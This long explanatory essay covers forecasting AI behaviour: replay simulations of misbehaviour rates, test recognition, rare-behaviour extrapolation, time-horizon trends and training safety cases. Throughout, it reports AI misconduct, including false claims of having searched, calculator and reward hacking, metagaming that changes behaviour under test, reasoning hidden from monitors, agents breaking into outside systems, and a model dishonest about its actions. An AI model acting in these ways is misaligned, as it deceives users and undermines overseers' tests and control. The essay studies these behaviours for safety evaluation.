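OpenAI's standard test for this category uses "challenging prompts", real conversations chosen because earlier models handled them badly. GPT-5.4 failed 5.7% of those for hate, about 150 times its failure rate in ordinary use. To forecast real rates from these scores, Williams and colleagues used data from the three earlier models to fit a line for each category, relating the logarithm of the test failure rate to the logarithm of the real rate. For hate, the forecast was 18.6 per 100,000. For non-violent wrongdoing, GPT-5.4 passed every challenging prompt, so the forecast was 0.7 per 100,000, while the real rate was 11.4 per 100,000.

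### Accuracy compared with repeating the old rate

OpenAI reports a median multiplicative error of 1.5 across all its forecasts, with tail errors roughly ten times larger. The correlation between forecast and observed rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

These figures are less impressive than they seem, because a misbehaviour that is common in one model is usually common in the next. Based on the rates that Williams and colleagues list for GPT-5.4, the simulation has a median error of about 1.5, and so does a forecast that repeats GPT-5.2's rates. Their correlations with the observed rates are also nearly equal, at 0.88 and 0.87 respectively.

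The simulation did better mainly where behaviour changed. These are some of the GPT-5.4 results, per 100,000 replies:

| | GPT-5.2 | Forecast | Observed | Error of forecast | Error of old rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6× | 2.2× |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0× | 1.6× |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | 1.3× | 2.6× |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0× | 2.5× |
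| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7× | 1.1× |
| Presenting uncertain claims as certain | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 | 1.4× | 1.0× |

The simulation had the smaller error in eight of the eleven categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in three of the nine that changed less. But a developer doesn't know before release which categories will change.

The simulation predicted the direction of large changes much better than the challenging prompts did. In 13 cases involving disallowed content, spread over three releases, the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation was right in 12 of these (92%) and the challenging prompts in 7 (54%). Three of the challenging prompts' six misses were in extremism, where no model failed any prompt, so the scores could not show a change. Over all 27 cases, including small changes, the simulation was right 20 times and the challenging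 prompts 16. On the full set of categories, which includes misaligned conduct, the simulation got 84% of the larger changes right.

The direction of a change is probably easier to predict because the forecast compares simulated rates for the old and new models on the same replayed traffic. Errors that affect both rates equally cancel out, as they do when a developer compares two pretraining corpora at one model size.

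Some errors are also regular enough to correct. The harassment forecasts were too low by factors of 1.8, 1.9 and 1.7 for the three releases. Multiplying the third forecast by the average of the first two factors would have given 68 per 100,000, close to the actual 63.4. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the next model, forecasts a harassment rate of 56 per 100,000 and acknowledges "significant biases" in such estimates. The old correction would raise this forecast to about 100, but Williams and colleagues have since changed how they generate the replies, so the correction may no longer apply.

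The formal tests support the method only weakly. Williams and colleagues registered the hypotheses that it would beat two baselines, the old rates and the challenging prompts. For the forecasts made before GPT-5.4's release, the p-values (the chance of a result at least this good if the method had no advantage) were 0.64 and 0.13, respectively. With the improved forecasts of April, they were 0.20 and 0.006. The researchers then found two mistakes in the baselines, including a rate of fabricated facts for GPT-5.2 recorded as 74 instead of 267.7. Correcting them changed the p-values to 0.66 and 0.047. Because the researchers made the corrections after seeing the outcomes, they don't treat the second result as confirmation.

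The simulation did badly on the first test largely because of one category, calculator hacking. Negative log-likelihood gives more weight to common behaviours. The simulation's large gain on lying about tools and its large loss on fabricated facts almost cancelled out, and calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining loss.

### Where the errors come from

A replay can mispredict behaviour because the replay software differs from the live product, or because users send the new model different messages. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations after release. Any gap between its rate in that replay and its real rate must come from the software, the tools or sampling noise, because the users' messages are from the same period. The difference between its replies to old and new conversations shows the effect of the changed messages.

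The replay software caused most of the largest forecast errors. With a perfect replay environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The search chatbot could have the same problem. If the search tool fails more often in the replay than in the product, the chatbot may have more or fewer occasions to report a search it didn't complete.

The result depends on how much the way people used ChatGPT changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, so it is weak evidence about a release that gives people a reason to use the product differently.

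Step 3, the search for new misbehaviour, is harder to evaluate. Calculator hacking, which appeared with GPT-5.1, was the only significant new kind of misalignment that Williams and colleagues know of in this traffic, and their search would have found it before release. But they ran this check with hindsight, on the most common misaligned behaviour in that model. For GPT-5.4, they searched about 700,000 real conversations and found nothing new. They conclude that no new kind of misalignment occurred in more than about 3 per 100,000 replies, because at that rate they would expect 20 cases, with a 0.5% chance of fewer than 10. This assumes that the search always finds a behaviour that appears at least ten times.

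Outsiders can instead replay public conversations, such as those in WildChat, which people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024 and agreed to make public. Forecasts made by replaying 100,000 of these conversations were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts made from OpenAI's recent private data. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would behave better 63.9% of the time. Outside auditors usually can't read a model's private reasoning either. Without it, the average error in forecasts of misaligned conduct rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though this difference could be due to chance.

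### Models that recognise tests

Developers who forecast a model's behaviour from a test assume that it will behave the same way outside the test. Suppose a chatbot falsely reports running a search in 200 of every 100,000 ordinary replies, but in only 20 when it classifies the conversation as a test. If it detects every test, the developer will measure the lower rate, and a larger test set will make that estimate more precise without correcting the error.

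Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 records of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use, to check how easily it could tell the two apart in different material. They also used monitors to search its reasoning as it worked for explicit statements that it was in an alignment test and for "metagaming", meaning any reasoning about how people or programs will oversee or grade it.

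| | Judged to be a test | States that it is being tested | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |

A model's ability to recognise a test when asked can differ greatly from how often it thinks about being tested unprompted, as SWE-Bench shows. But in the tests for scheming and reward hacking, the monitors also judged that metagaming often influenced the model's decisions. Those tests may therefore be a poor guide to how often the model would scheme in ordinary use, although they can still show that it is capable of scheming.

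GPT-5.2 misclassified about one in twenty real conversations as tests, often because a user was trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. If the chatbot in the invented example misclassified real conversations at the same rate, it would make about 191 false reports per 100,000 replies in both the replay and real use (0.95 × 200 + 0.05 × 20).

The simulation has slightly lower rates than real use on all three measures. In a forum discussion of the work, Williams and colleagues suggest this is because tool errors and other unexpected events make the model suspect a test, and these may be rarer in a simple replay. The evidence is also limited because GPT-5.2 was replaying its own conversations. In a real forecast, the new model continues a conversation in which its predecessor wrote the earlier replies, and it might notice that the style isn't its own.

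### Agents with simulated tools

A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, such as editing files or sending requests over a network. The developer usually can't restore every outside system to its earlier state, and giving an unreleased model access to live systems could cause the damage the developer is trying to forecast.

Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model invent the tools' responses. They used about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. The simulator had the original record of each task, including any failures, and the code as it stood at the time. It could also look up past tool responses and had read-only access to some network services. If the new agent repeated an earlier command, the simulator could give the earlier result. Earlier results help less when the new agent takes a different approach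 from the old one.

To test the realism, the researchers showed GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated ending to the same task and asked which was real. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% of the time, almost exactly chance, when it had all of them. They had spent eight rounds improving the simulator's instructions against this judge and the judge's instructions against the simulator, so a different judge might still find differences. They also had GPT-5.4 replay its own Codex work, and the misalignment rates in the replay were close to the real ones.

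OpenAI used this method on GPT-5.5 and forecast that it would misbehave slightly more than GPT-5.4, mostly in minor ways, such as acting when the user had only asked a question. About 0.01% of each model's final turns reached severity 3 on a scale of 0 to 4, and none reached 4. OpenAI also tested whether the monitor could detect unfamiliar misbehaviour by deleting each known category from its instructions in turn. The monitor still rated 95% of the severity 3 cases at least 2, but it rated fewer than half of them 3. Human reviewers mainly read cases rated 3 or 4, so they could have missed most of these severity 3 cases.

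OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation on more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Part of this drop could be due to the monitoring, because OpenAI also found that Astra is less likely to write incriminating information in its reasoning. There is also less evidence that forecasts work for agents than for chat. Williams and colleagues published agent forecasts for GPT-5.5 without the rates observed after release, so the main evidence for agents is still GPT-5.4's replay of its own work.

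### Behaviours too rare to count

OpenAI doesn't expect its simulation to measure anything rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a million replays.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from each query by estimating its elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer will show the behaviour. A query that the model has refused in every trial may still have an elicitation probability of one in a million. The researchers then examine how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of queries.

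Their argument comes from extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Averages of many random quantities tend towards a bell curve, and under fairly general conditions the largest values tend towards one of three other shapes. Jones and colleagues give reasons to expect one of these, the Gumbel distribution, once they convert each probability p into the score

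ψ = −log(−log p)

For a Gumbel tail, the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above ψ falls in a straight line as ψ rises. Let Q(n) be the probability that only one query in n exceeds, which is roughly the highest to expect among n queries. The straight line then implies

−log Q(n) = A·n^(−k)

where A and k are constants. This has the same form as OpenAI's formula for GPT-4's programming scores, with the number of queries in place of compute. The researchers fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it.

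Suppose a developer tests 5,000 queries. The tenth-highest elicitation probability is one in a million and the highest is about 1 in 32,000. As powers of ten, these are 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴·⁵, so a tenfold increase in queries multiplied the exponent by 0.75. If that continues, the forecast is:

| Number of queries | Highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|
| 500 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 5,000 (the test) | 1 in 32,000 |
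| 50,000 | 1 in 2,400 |
| 500,000 | 1 in 340 |
| 5,000,000 | 1 in 79 |

With one answer per query, the chance of seeing any harmful answer during the test is less than 1 in 10,000. Over 5 million queries, the chance is about one in four because the risks from the queries in the tail add up, even though no single query is likely to produce a harmful answer.

Estimating a probability of one in a million by sampling would take millions of answers. Jones and colleagues mostly avoided this by choosing a specific harmful sentence and calculating the probability that the model would write it, which takes a single pass through the model. This calculation leaves out answers that give the same information in other words, so it is a stand-in for the probability that the model gives the information at all.

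The researchers tested the forecasts on four Claude models, using requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote up to 100,000 requests per substance. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 of these as the test and 10,000 to 90,000 others to represent deployment. For comparison, they also made forecasts by fitting a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the ten highest.

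Forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. For forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, this rose to 86%. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders for the bell curve. Since most forecasts were within a factor of ten, some of the others must have been wrong by a factor of thousands to make the average so high. The method underestimated the probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve. For a safety decision, that difference may matter more than the average error.

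The errors were smaller in two tests closer to ordinary use. In the first, Jones and colleagues varied the standing instructions given to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and forecast the highest probability that it would choose a misaligned action, such as seeking power, on two-option questions. The average error was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the bell curve. Developers most need a forecast when no instruction they tested has raised the probability above 0.5, and in those cases the errors were larger, at 0.14 compared with 0.18 for the bell curve. In the second test, they sampled real answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a keyword that would make the instructions in those answers useful. The average error was 0.17, and the forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the highest probability would exceed 0.5.

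Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary for general readers, describes using a test of a few thousand queries to calculate the risk over millions. Nobody has checked a forecast of that size. Tests of the method covered at most three orders of magnitude, and generating the millions or billions of queries needed to check a larger forecast would be too expensive. As with scaling laws, a small error in the slope causes a larger error the further the forecast extends, and the slope here depends on only ten queries.

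### New users, long conversations and new uses

Forecasters could combine the two methods, since replayed conversations are more realistic than requests written by a language model, and elicitation probabilities can reveal risks too rare to count. Williams and colleagues propose a similar approach, replaying risky conversations more often than they occur and then correcting for the oversampling. Either way, the forecast would cover only situations like those in the sample.

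Users adapt to a new model. Someone whose harmful request fails can rewrite it after reading the refusal, so each attempt depends on the last. Jones and colleagues assume that queries come from one fixed distribution and that attackers don't adjust. Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.4's real behaviour over only two weeks, beginning a week after release, which gave users little time to discover what the model would do. OpenAI can also change users' behaviour by responding to a forecast, for example with a new safeguard.

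Long interactions are also hard to replay. A replayed conversation may already contain many turns, but the new model writes only one reply. If the model flatters users a little more with each reply, a single reply won't show how much it would flatter them after twenty. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement when they simulated several turns, though they describe those experiments as preliminary. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI ran separate tests on mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance, in which a simulated user responded to the model over a long conversation and the grader checked every reply. The simulated users were deliberately adversarial, so the results don't show how often problems would occur in ordinary use.

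Replaying old conversations can't test a use that earlier models didn't have. Suppose the new search chatbot can also book flights. The old conversations contain no bookings, so none of the replayed responses will falsely claim to have booked a flight, even if the chatbot would often do so after release. A trial with a small group of users would provide the missing conversations. Jones and colleagues suggest continuing to update the forecast after release, using the highest elicitation probability observed so far to estimate how much longer the model can run at low risk.

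## The record of human forecasts about coming systems

Replaying conversations requires a finished model. Until then, people have to extend a trend from past systems or rely on their own judgement. Enough of these forecasts can now be compared with what happened to show how large the errors tend to be.

### Extending the time horizon

The best-known trend comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR measures a model's ability by the length of the software tasks it can complete, based on how long they take a skilled person. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR runs a model six times on each of more than a hundred tasks and fits an S-shaped curve to its success rate as the tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The model usually works several times faster than a person.

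If the horizon doubles every d days, then after t days it will be 2^(t/d) times as long. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put Claude Opus 4.5, which came out on 24 November 2025, at 320 minutes. The doubling time was 89 days for models since 2024, but 196 days for the whole series since 2019. Extending both trends to the release dates of two later models gives:

| Model | Doubling in 89 days | Doubling in 196 days | Measured |
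|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (73 days later) | 9.4 hours | 6.9 hours | 11 h 59 min |
| GPT-6 Astra (283 days later) | 48 hours | 14.5 hours | about a work week |

Both forecasts for Opus 4.6 were too low, by factors of 1.3 and 1.7. The comparison is inexact because in March METR corrected a statistical mistake that had inflated recent values by differing amounts. If the correction lowered the figure for Opus 4.5 by 20%, about the largest reduction for any model, the forecasts would have been 7.5 and 5.5 hours, and the errors would have been larger.

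The result is also too imprecise to determine which doubling time was right. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours. From a starting point of 320 minutes, that range is consistent with anything from no progress to a doubling every 20 days.

Astra provides a better test because the two forecasts had more time to separate. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, in measurements METR published in November 2026, Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon now doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If a work week is 40 hours, the fast trend was off by a factor of 1.2 and the slow one by 2.8. The work-week figure is rounded, second-hand and based on a new set of tasks, so the fast trend's close match may be partly luck, but the slow trend does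 look too slow.

It was harder to know beforehand which growth rate would hold. According to the forum post *METR Time Horizons*, METR's original report estimated that the time horizon doubled every seven months, but noted, based on only six models, that progress might have sped up to a doubling every three to five months. People could also overestimate progress. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, recalls reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress, which might have meant a horizon of eight hours by August 2025. GPT-5, released that month, reached about 2 hours 17 minutes.

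### When the test runs out of long tasks

To find where the curve crosses 50%, METR needs tasks that the model usually fails. Suppose a suite has 20 tasks that take 16 hours each and none longer, and a model solves 80% of the four-hour tasks. If it solves 12 of the 20 long ones, a logistic curve through the two success rates puts its horizon at 28 hours. If it solves 13, the estimate is 49 hours, and one more success almost triples that to 141 hours.

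By February 2026, METR's suite had 19 software-engineering tasks with an estimated length of more than eight hours, and Cotra reports that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. Many of those lengths were guesses, because no one had completed the task under timed conditions. METR had only just increased its number of long tasks from 14 to 31, but its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already called the expanded suite nearly saturated. METR now labels any measurement above 16 hours unreliable. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) concludes that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 could have been real or a statistical artefact.

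A trend can become impossible to check well before it stops. Adding longer tasks makes it possible to measure the models again, but it also changes the measure. When METR changed its task suite in January, its estimate of Opus 4.5's time horizon rose from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes, although the model was the same.

Progress may be uneven even when AI time horizons double at a steady rate. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Difficulty hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A trend line fitted to models that crossed the easy range would overestimate later gains in time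 horizon unless progress speeds up.

Cotra doubts that the measure stays meaningful for very long tasks. A person debugging one failing test has to hold the whole problem in mind, but a team can split a month-long project into smaller pieces. If AI agents could split up projects the same way, a model that reliably handled 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of almost any size, though Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work.

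### Real research tasks

METR's tasks mostly have clear instructions and automatic scoring, so a forecast of the horizon can be right and still mislead a developer about ordinary work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents completed the company's own research tasks without help:

| Human time needed | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
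| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Extending these rates to shorter tasks with a logistic curve puts the 50% point at roughly 50 minutes in March and a little over 2 hours in October. These estimates are very rough because each month has only two data points, but both are far below a work week. The growth rate differs less, at about one doubling every five months.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from such data that extrapolations of METR's chart greatly overestimate what AI can do in real research, and that the gap is growing. He seems right about the size of the gap, but its rate of growth is less certain because OpenAI's figures cover only a few months and depend heavily on the mix of tasks. In October, agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but 25% of those that involved writing code for running models.

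METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes open-ended tasks, such as designing a new AI evaluation, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR's staff did not consider any of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

### Experts and panels

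In her own forecast, Cotra used judgement to adjust a trend in the right direction, but by too little. On 14 January 2026 she predicted the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours. Because growth might have sped up, she raised her median to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th of 40. By early March she thought this forecast was much too conservative and guessed more than 100 hours. The November figure of about a work week is already near her original 80th percentile, with some of the year left.

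The Forecasting Research Institute asks panels of AI experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments, to predict AI progress. On LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of difficult programming problems, the forecast was 14% and the actual score was 33%. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* also cites an earlier study in which both groups underestimated progress on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, a test of reading long passages. Individual forecasts varied widely around the panel's median, however, and a quarter of the superforecasters expected a score of at least 60% on the programming problems by 2030.

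Some well-known individuals were much too optimistic about AI progress. *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of public forecasts, lists Elon Musk's prediction that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025 and rates it mostly false. Another forecaster gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year. None did, so the forecast has a Brier score of 0.36, worse than the 0.25 for a forecast of 50%. One miss is weak evidence about a forecaster's calibration, and people who make bold public predictions are not a representative sample.

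### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and others published in April 2025, is unusually easy to check because it includes numerical predictions as well as a story. The AI Futures Project graded its own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), which expresses each result as a pace, where 1 means reality moved as fast as the scenario and 0.5 means half as fast. For example, the scenario predicted that a leading company would be worth $500 billion in June 2025, about two months after publication. OpenAI had reached that value by October, about six months after publication, so the pace was roughly a third.

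Overall, progress ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. That figure depends on how the predictions are weighted. The median for the 15 individual predictions was 84%, but seven of them concern computing power, which mostly grew on schedule, so the group preferred to count each category once.

OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the forecast, at about $20 billion a year against a predicted $18 billion. The clearest miss was on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models fix real software faults. The best score was 72% when the group made its prediction. The group forecast 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best was 74.5%. The forecast missed by 10.5 points, while predicting no change would have missed by 2.5, so the forecast's skill was −3.2.

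Respondents to a separate survey also overestimated the result on this test, forecasting 88% for the end of 2025 when the actual figure was 81%. But they underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by a factor of about two. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, overshooting gives forecasters as a whole little reason to change their views much.

How far scores on a test have moved along their S-shaped curve may explain some of these opposite errors. Scores near the top have little room to improve, and the unsolved problems are the hardest, while scores near the bottom may be about to rise quickly. A forecaster who expects similar gains on every test will then overestimate progress on old tests and underestimate it on new ones.

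The grades can change with new evidence. In early 2026 the AI Futures Project judged that AI was speeding up AI research less than the scenario had predicted, mainly because the group had lowered its estimate of the starting point. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) suggests otherwise. Its main finding, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, is that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI. According to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times.

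*AI 2027* also gives the figure 1.9 for the end of 2026, but that figure is for the speed of software research rather than the growth of benchmark scores, so the match proves little. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the conclusion.

Kokotajlo's reputation as a forecaster rests partly on his 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like*. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes the essay as remarkably accurate, with some exceptions. He expected AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but it did so in 2022. He also expected a rise in AI-generated propaganda that did not happen. The essay is impressive, but people remember it because it was accurate, so it is a poor guide to how accurate such essays usually are.

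### Steinhardt's GPT-2030

In *What will GPT-2030 look like?* (2023), Jacob Steinhardt tried to describe a whole system seven years ahead. He argued that people usually start from the best current model and add whatever improvements feel reasonable, which underestimates progress in a fast-moving field. He had made this mistake with Minerva, a model whose mathematical ability surprised him and many competitive forecasters. His remedy was to measure the past rate of progress and extend it into the future.

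He predicted that the system would be superhuman at specific tasks, work quickly, run in many parallel copies, pool what the copies learned, and handle more kinds of data. Two of his more specific forecasts can already be partly checked.

One of Steinhardt's forecasts was that AI would outcompete most professional mathematicians where a computer can check the work. Zvi reports in *AI #196* that Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, in November 2026. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. This suggests that Steinhardt's date was, if anything, too late, though a single result achieved with a human partner doesn't show that AI outcompetes most mathematicians across their work.

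Steinhardt's other forecast was that AI would run machine-learning experiments and write up the results, while people chose the direction and evaluated the findings. This describes OpenAI and Anthropic in late 2026 fairly well, except that the agents still fail at many of the shorter tasks. But the division of labour may not last as long as Steinhardt expected. METR sees signs that fully autonomous work will soon play a larger role at Anthropic, and by 2030 researchers may direct much less of the work.

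### Forecasts of conduct

Steinhardt's five properties all concern what the system can do or how people will run it. Likewise, the AI Futures Project's numerical grades cover test scores, time horizons, money, research speed and computing power, but not how often systems misbehave.

*AI 2027* predicted that the AI of late 2025 would often be sycophantic and would hide evidence of failure in a few rigged demonstrations. It also predicted no more incidents in real use as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, such as Google's Gemini telling a user to die. The group could grade these predictions about conduct only in words. For example, the last prediction excluded behaviour that users had deliberately prompted, but when xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler" in 2025, the behaviour was only partly prompted.

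Suppose a forecaster had given a 90% chance that no such incident would happen. Their Brier score would be 0.81 if MechaHitler counts as an incident and 0.01 if it doesn't, so the definition affects the score more than anything the forecaster knew about AI. A reader of the forum version of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* made a similar objection to the word "aligned", which nobody can grade the way they can grade a SWE-bench score.

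We therefore can't tell from this record whether people predict capability better than conduct. Emergent misalignment surprised researchers, but a forecast can be scored only if someone wrote down a probability beforehand. Nobody seems to have counted how many human forecasts of conduct meet that standard. OpenAI's registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 do, but they came from running the finished model.

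People could also forecast rates of misbehaviour before training, as in the example of the search chatbot. Outsiders could take part only if the developer published the rate after release. Test scores and revenue usually become public anyway, which may be one reason people have forecast them much more often.

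## How developers and regulators use predictions before training

A developer planning a training run can't wait for better forecasts, because it must make its first decisions before there is a model to test, and later ones, such as whether to continue the run, while the model is still changing.

### Choosing the settings

Hyperparameters are settings, such as the learning rate, that a developer fixes before training. Developers can find good values by trying many, but this is practical only on small models, and the learning rate that suits a small model is usually too high for a large one.

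Some arithmetic shows why. Consider one of the numbers that a layer of the network computes:

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

The x's are outputs of the previous layer, the w's are parameters, and n is the width of the layer. Adam, a widely used training method, moves each parameter by roughly the learning rate η at each step, whatever the width. Most of these moves push y in the same direction, so y changes by roughly ηn times the typical size of an input. If the layer becomes ten times as wide and η stays the same, each step changes y about ten times as much, and training may become unstable. Lowering η by the same factor keeps ηn constant. If a learning rate of 0.004 works best at a width of 256, the developer would use 0.000125 at a width of 8,192.

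Greg Yang, Edward Hu and colleagues worked out rules of this kind for every part of a network, including the size of its starting parameters. In 2022 they showed that under these rules the best settings stay nearly the same as the network gets wider. A developer can therefore tune a narrow model and copy its settings to a wide one, a method the team called µTransfer. In one test, they tuned a model with 40 million parameters and used its settings to train one with 6.7 billion. The tuning took about 7% as much compute as pretraining the large model. Developers can also find the best learning rate at several small sizes and extend the trend to larger ones, as scaling laws do for loss.

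Both methods can mislead if the large run differs from the small ones in more than size. The argument about ηn concerns width, so the developer can't use it to set the learning rate for a deeper network or a longer run, either of which can shift the best rate.

The risk is greater when the setting is a reward, because a small model may respond to it differently from a large one. Suppose the developer of the search chatbot first tries its reward on a small model. As before, an answer earns 1 point if it is correct and 0.1 if it reports a search. The reward now deducts 0.05 for each real search, because searches are slow.

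| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without searching | 30% | 88% |
| Correct after searching | 60% | 90% |
| Average reward for a false report | 0.40 | 0.98 |
| Average reward for a real search | 0.65 | 0.95 |

In the small model, training would favour real searches. The large model already knows most of the answers, so it would get slightly more reward for falsely reporting a search than for doing one. The ranking of the two behaviours changes with model size, as the ranking of two pretraining corpora can. Repeating the pilot with more random seeds wouldn't reveal this, but the developer could find it without any training by measuring how much searching improves the current chatbot's answers.

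### Starting a run and letting it continue

In August 2026 OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run while it trained and tested models at a smaller scale. It wanted to see how they behaved and whether its safeguards worked, to help decide whether the large run was safe to start. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems the month before, and it had early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the most dangerous level of hacking ability that it tracks. Small runs are weaker evidence about this kind of danger than about loss, since a smaller run may produce a model that lacks the dangerous ability.

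OpenAI has since proposed a more formal procedure based on safety cases, which other industries have long used. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extended the idea to the decision to develop a system, including training it. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. OpenAI treats a full safety case as an aspiration. It doubts that one can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

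Parts of the documentation require prediction. According to the outline in Zvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, developers should analyse earlier runs, back-test their measures of alignment and stress-test the model under worst-case conditions. They should also hold "pre-mortems", in which people describe, before the run, how it might go wrong. Reviewing the training tasks and graders can reveal rewards that encourage cheating, such as the search bonus.

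Most of the other measures limit the damage if the predictions are wrong. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes sandboxes (environments that restrict what a model can reach), live monitoring that can pause a run automatically, and records that the model can't alter. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the later use of the model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company relies more on sandboxing and monitoring during training because it is less certain of a model's alignment at that stage.

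A good sandbox contains a model whatever its propensities, so the developer needs to know much less about them. But the developer still has to predict the model's abilities, because the sandbox must also hold the stronger model that training will produce. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the sandbox. This only tests it against existing models, so OpenAI still has to judge how much margin the next one requires. OpenAI concluded from the Hugging Face incident that sandboxing alone isn't enough.

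Once training starts, the developer can replace some of its predictions with observations. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* says that the company tracks how often monitors flag misaligned behaviour during reinforcement learning, and uses the results to decide whether to continue, change or pause a run. It calls how well such measurements generalise to unfamiliar situations a central research question. In one study, models that often reasoned about how people would grade them respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, the opposite of what one might expect. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests gave a useful ranking even though the rates differed.

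In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal report that Zvi quotes, it was less honest about which actions it had taken and continued tasks without asking permission. OpenAI hopes to use the same base model for further reinforcement learning. Testing the finished model kept these faults from the public, but it came too late to save the compute used in the training that produced them.

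Zvi thinks the guidelines would be a large improvement but would not be a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He also wants blocked attempts at misbehaviour to count as incidents. That seems right if the aim is prediction, because a developer learns as much about a model's tendency to misbehave from a blocked attempt as from a successful one.

Another risk is motivated reasoning by people who set out to argue that a system is safe. *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* raises this worry, but also notes that writing the argument down makes researchers confront assumptions they might otherwise miss. Its example, from the researcher Joshua Clymer, is a problem too rare to appear in tests but common enough to occur in deployment.

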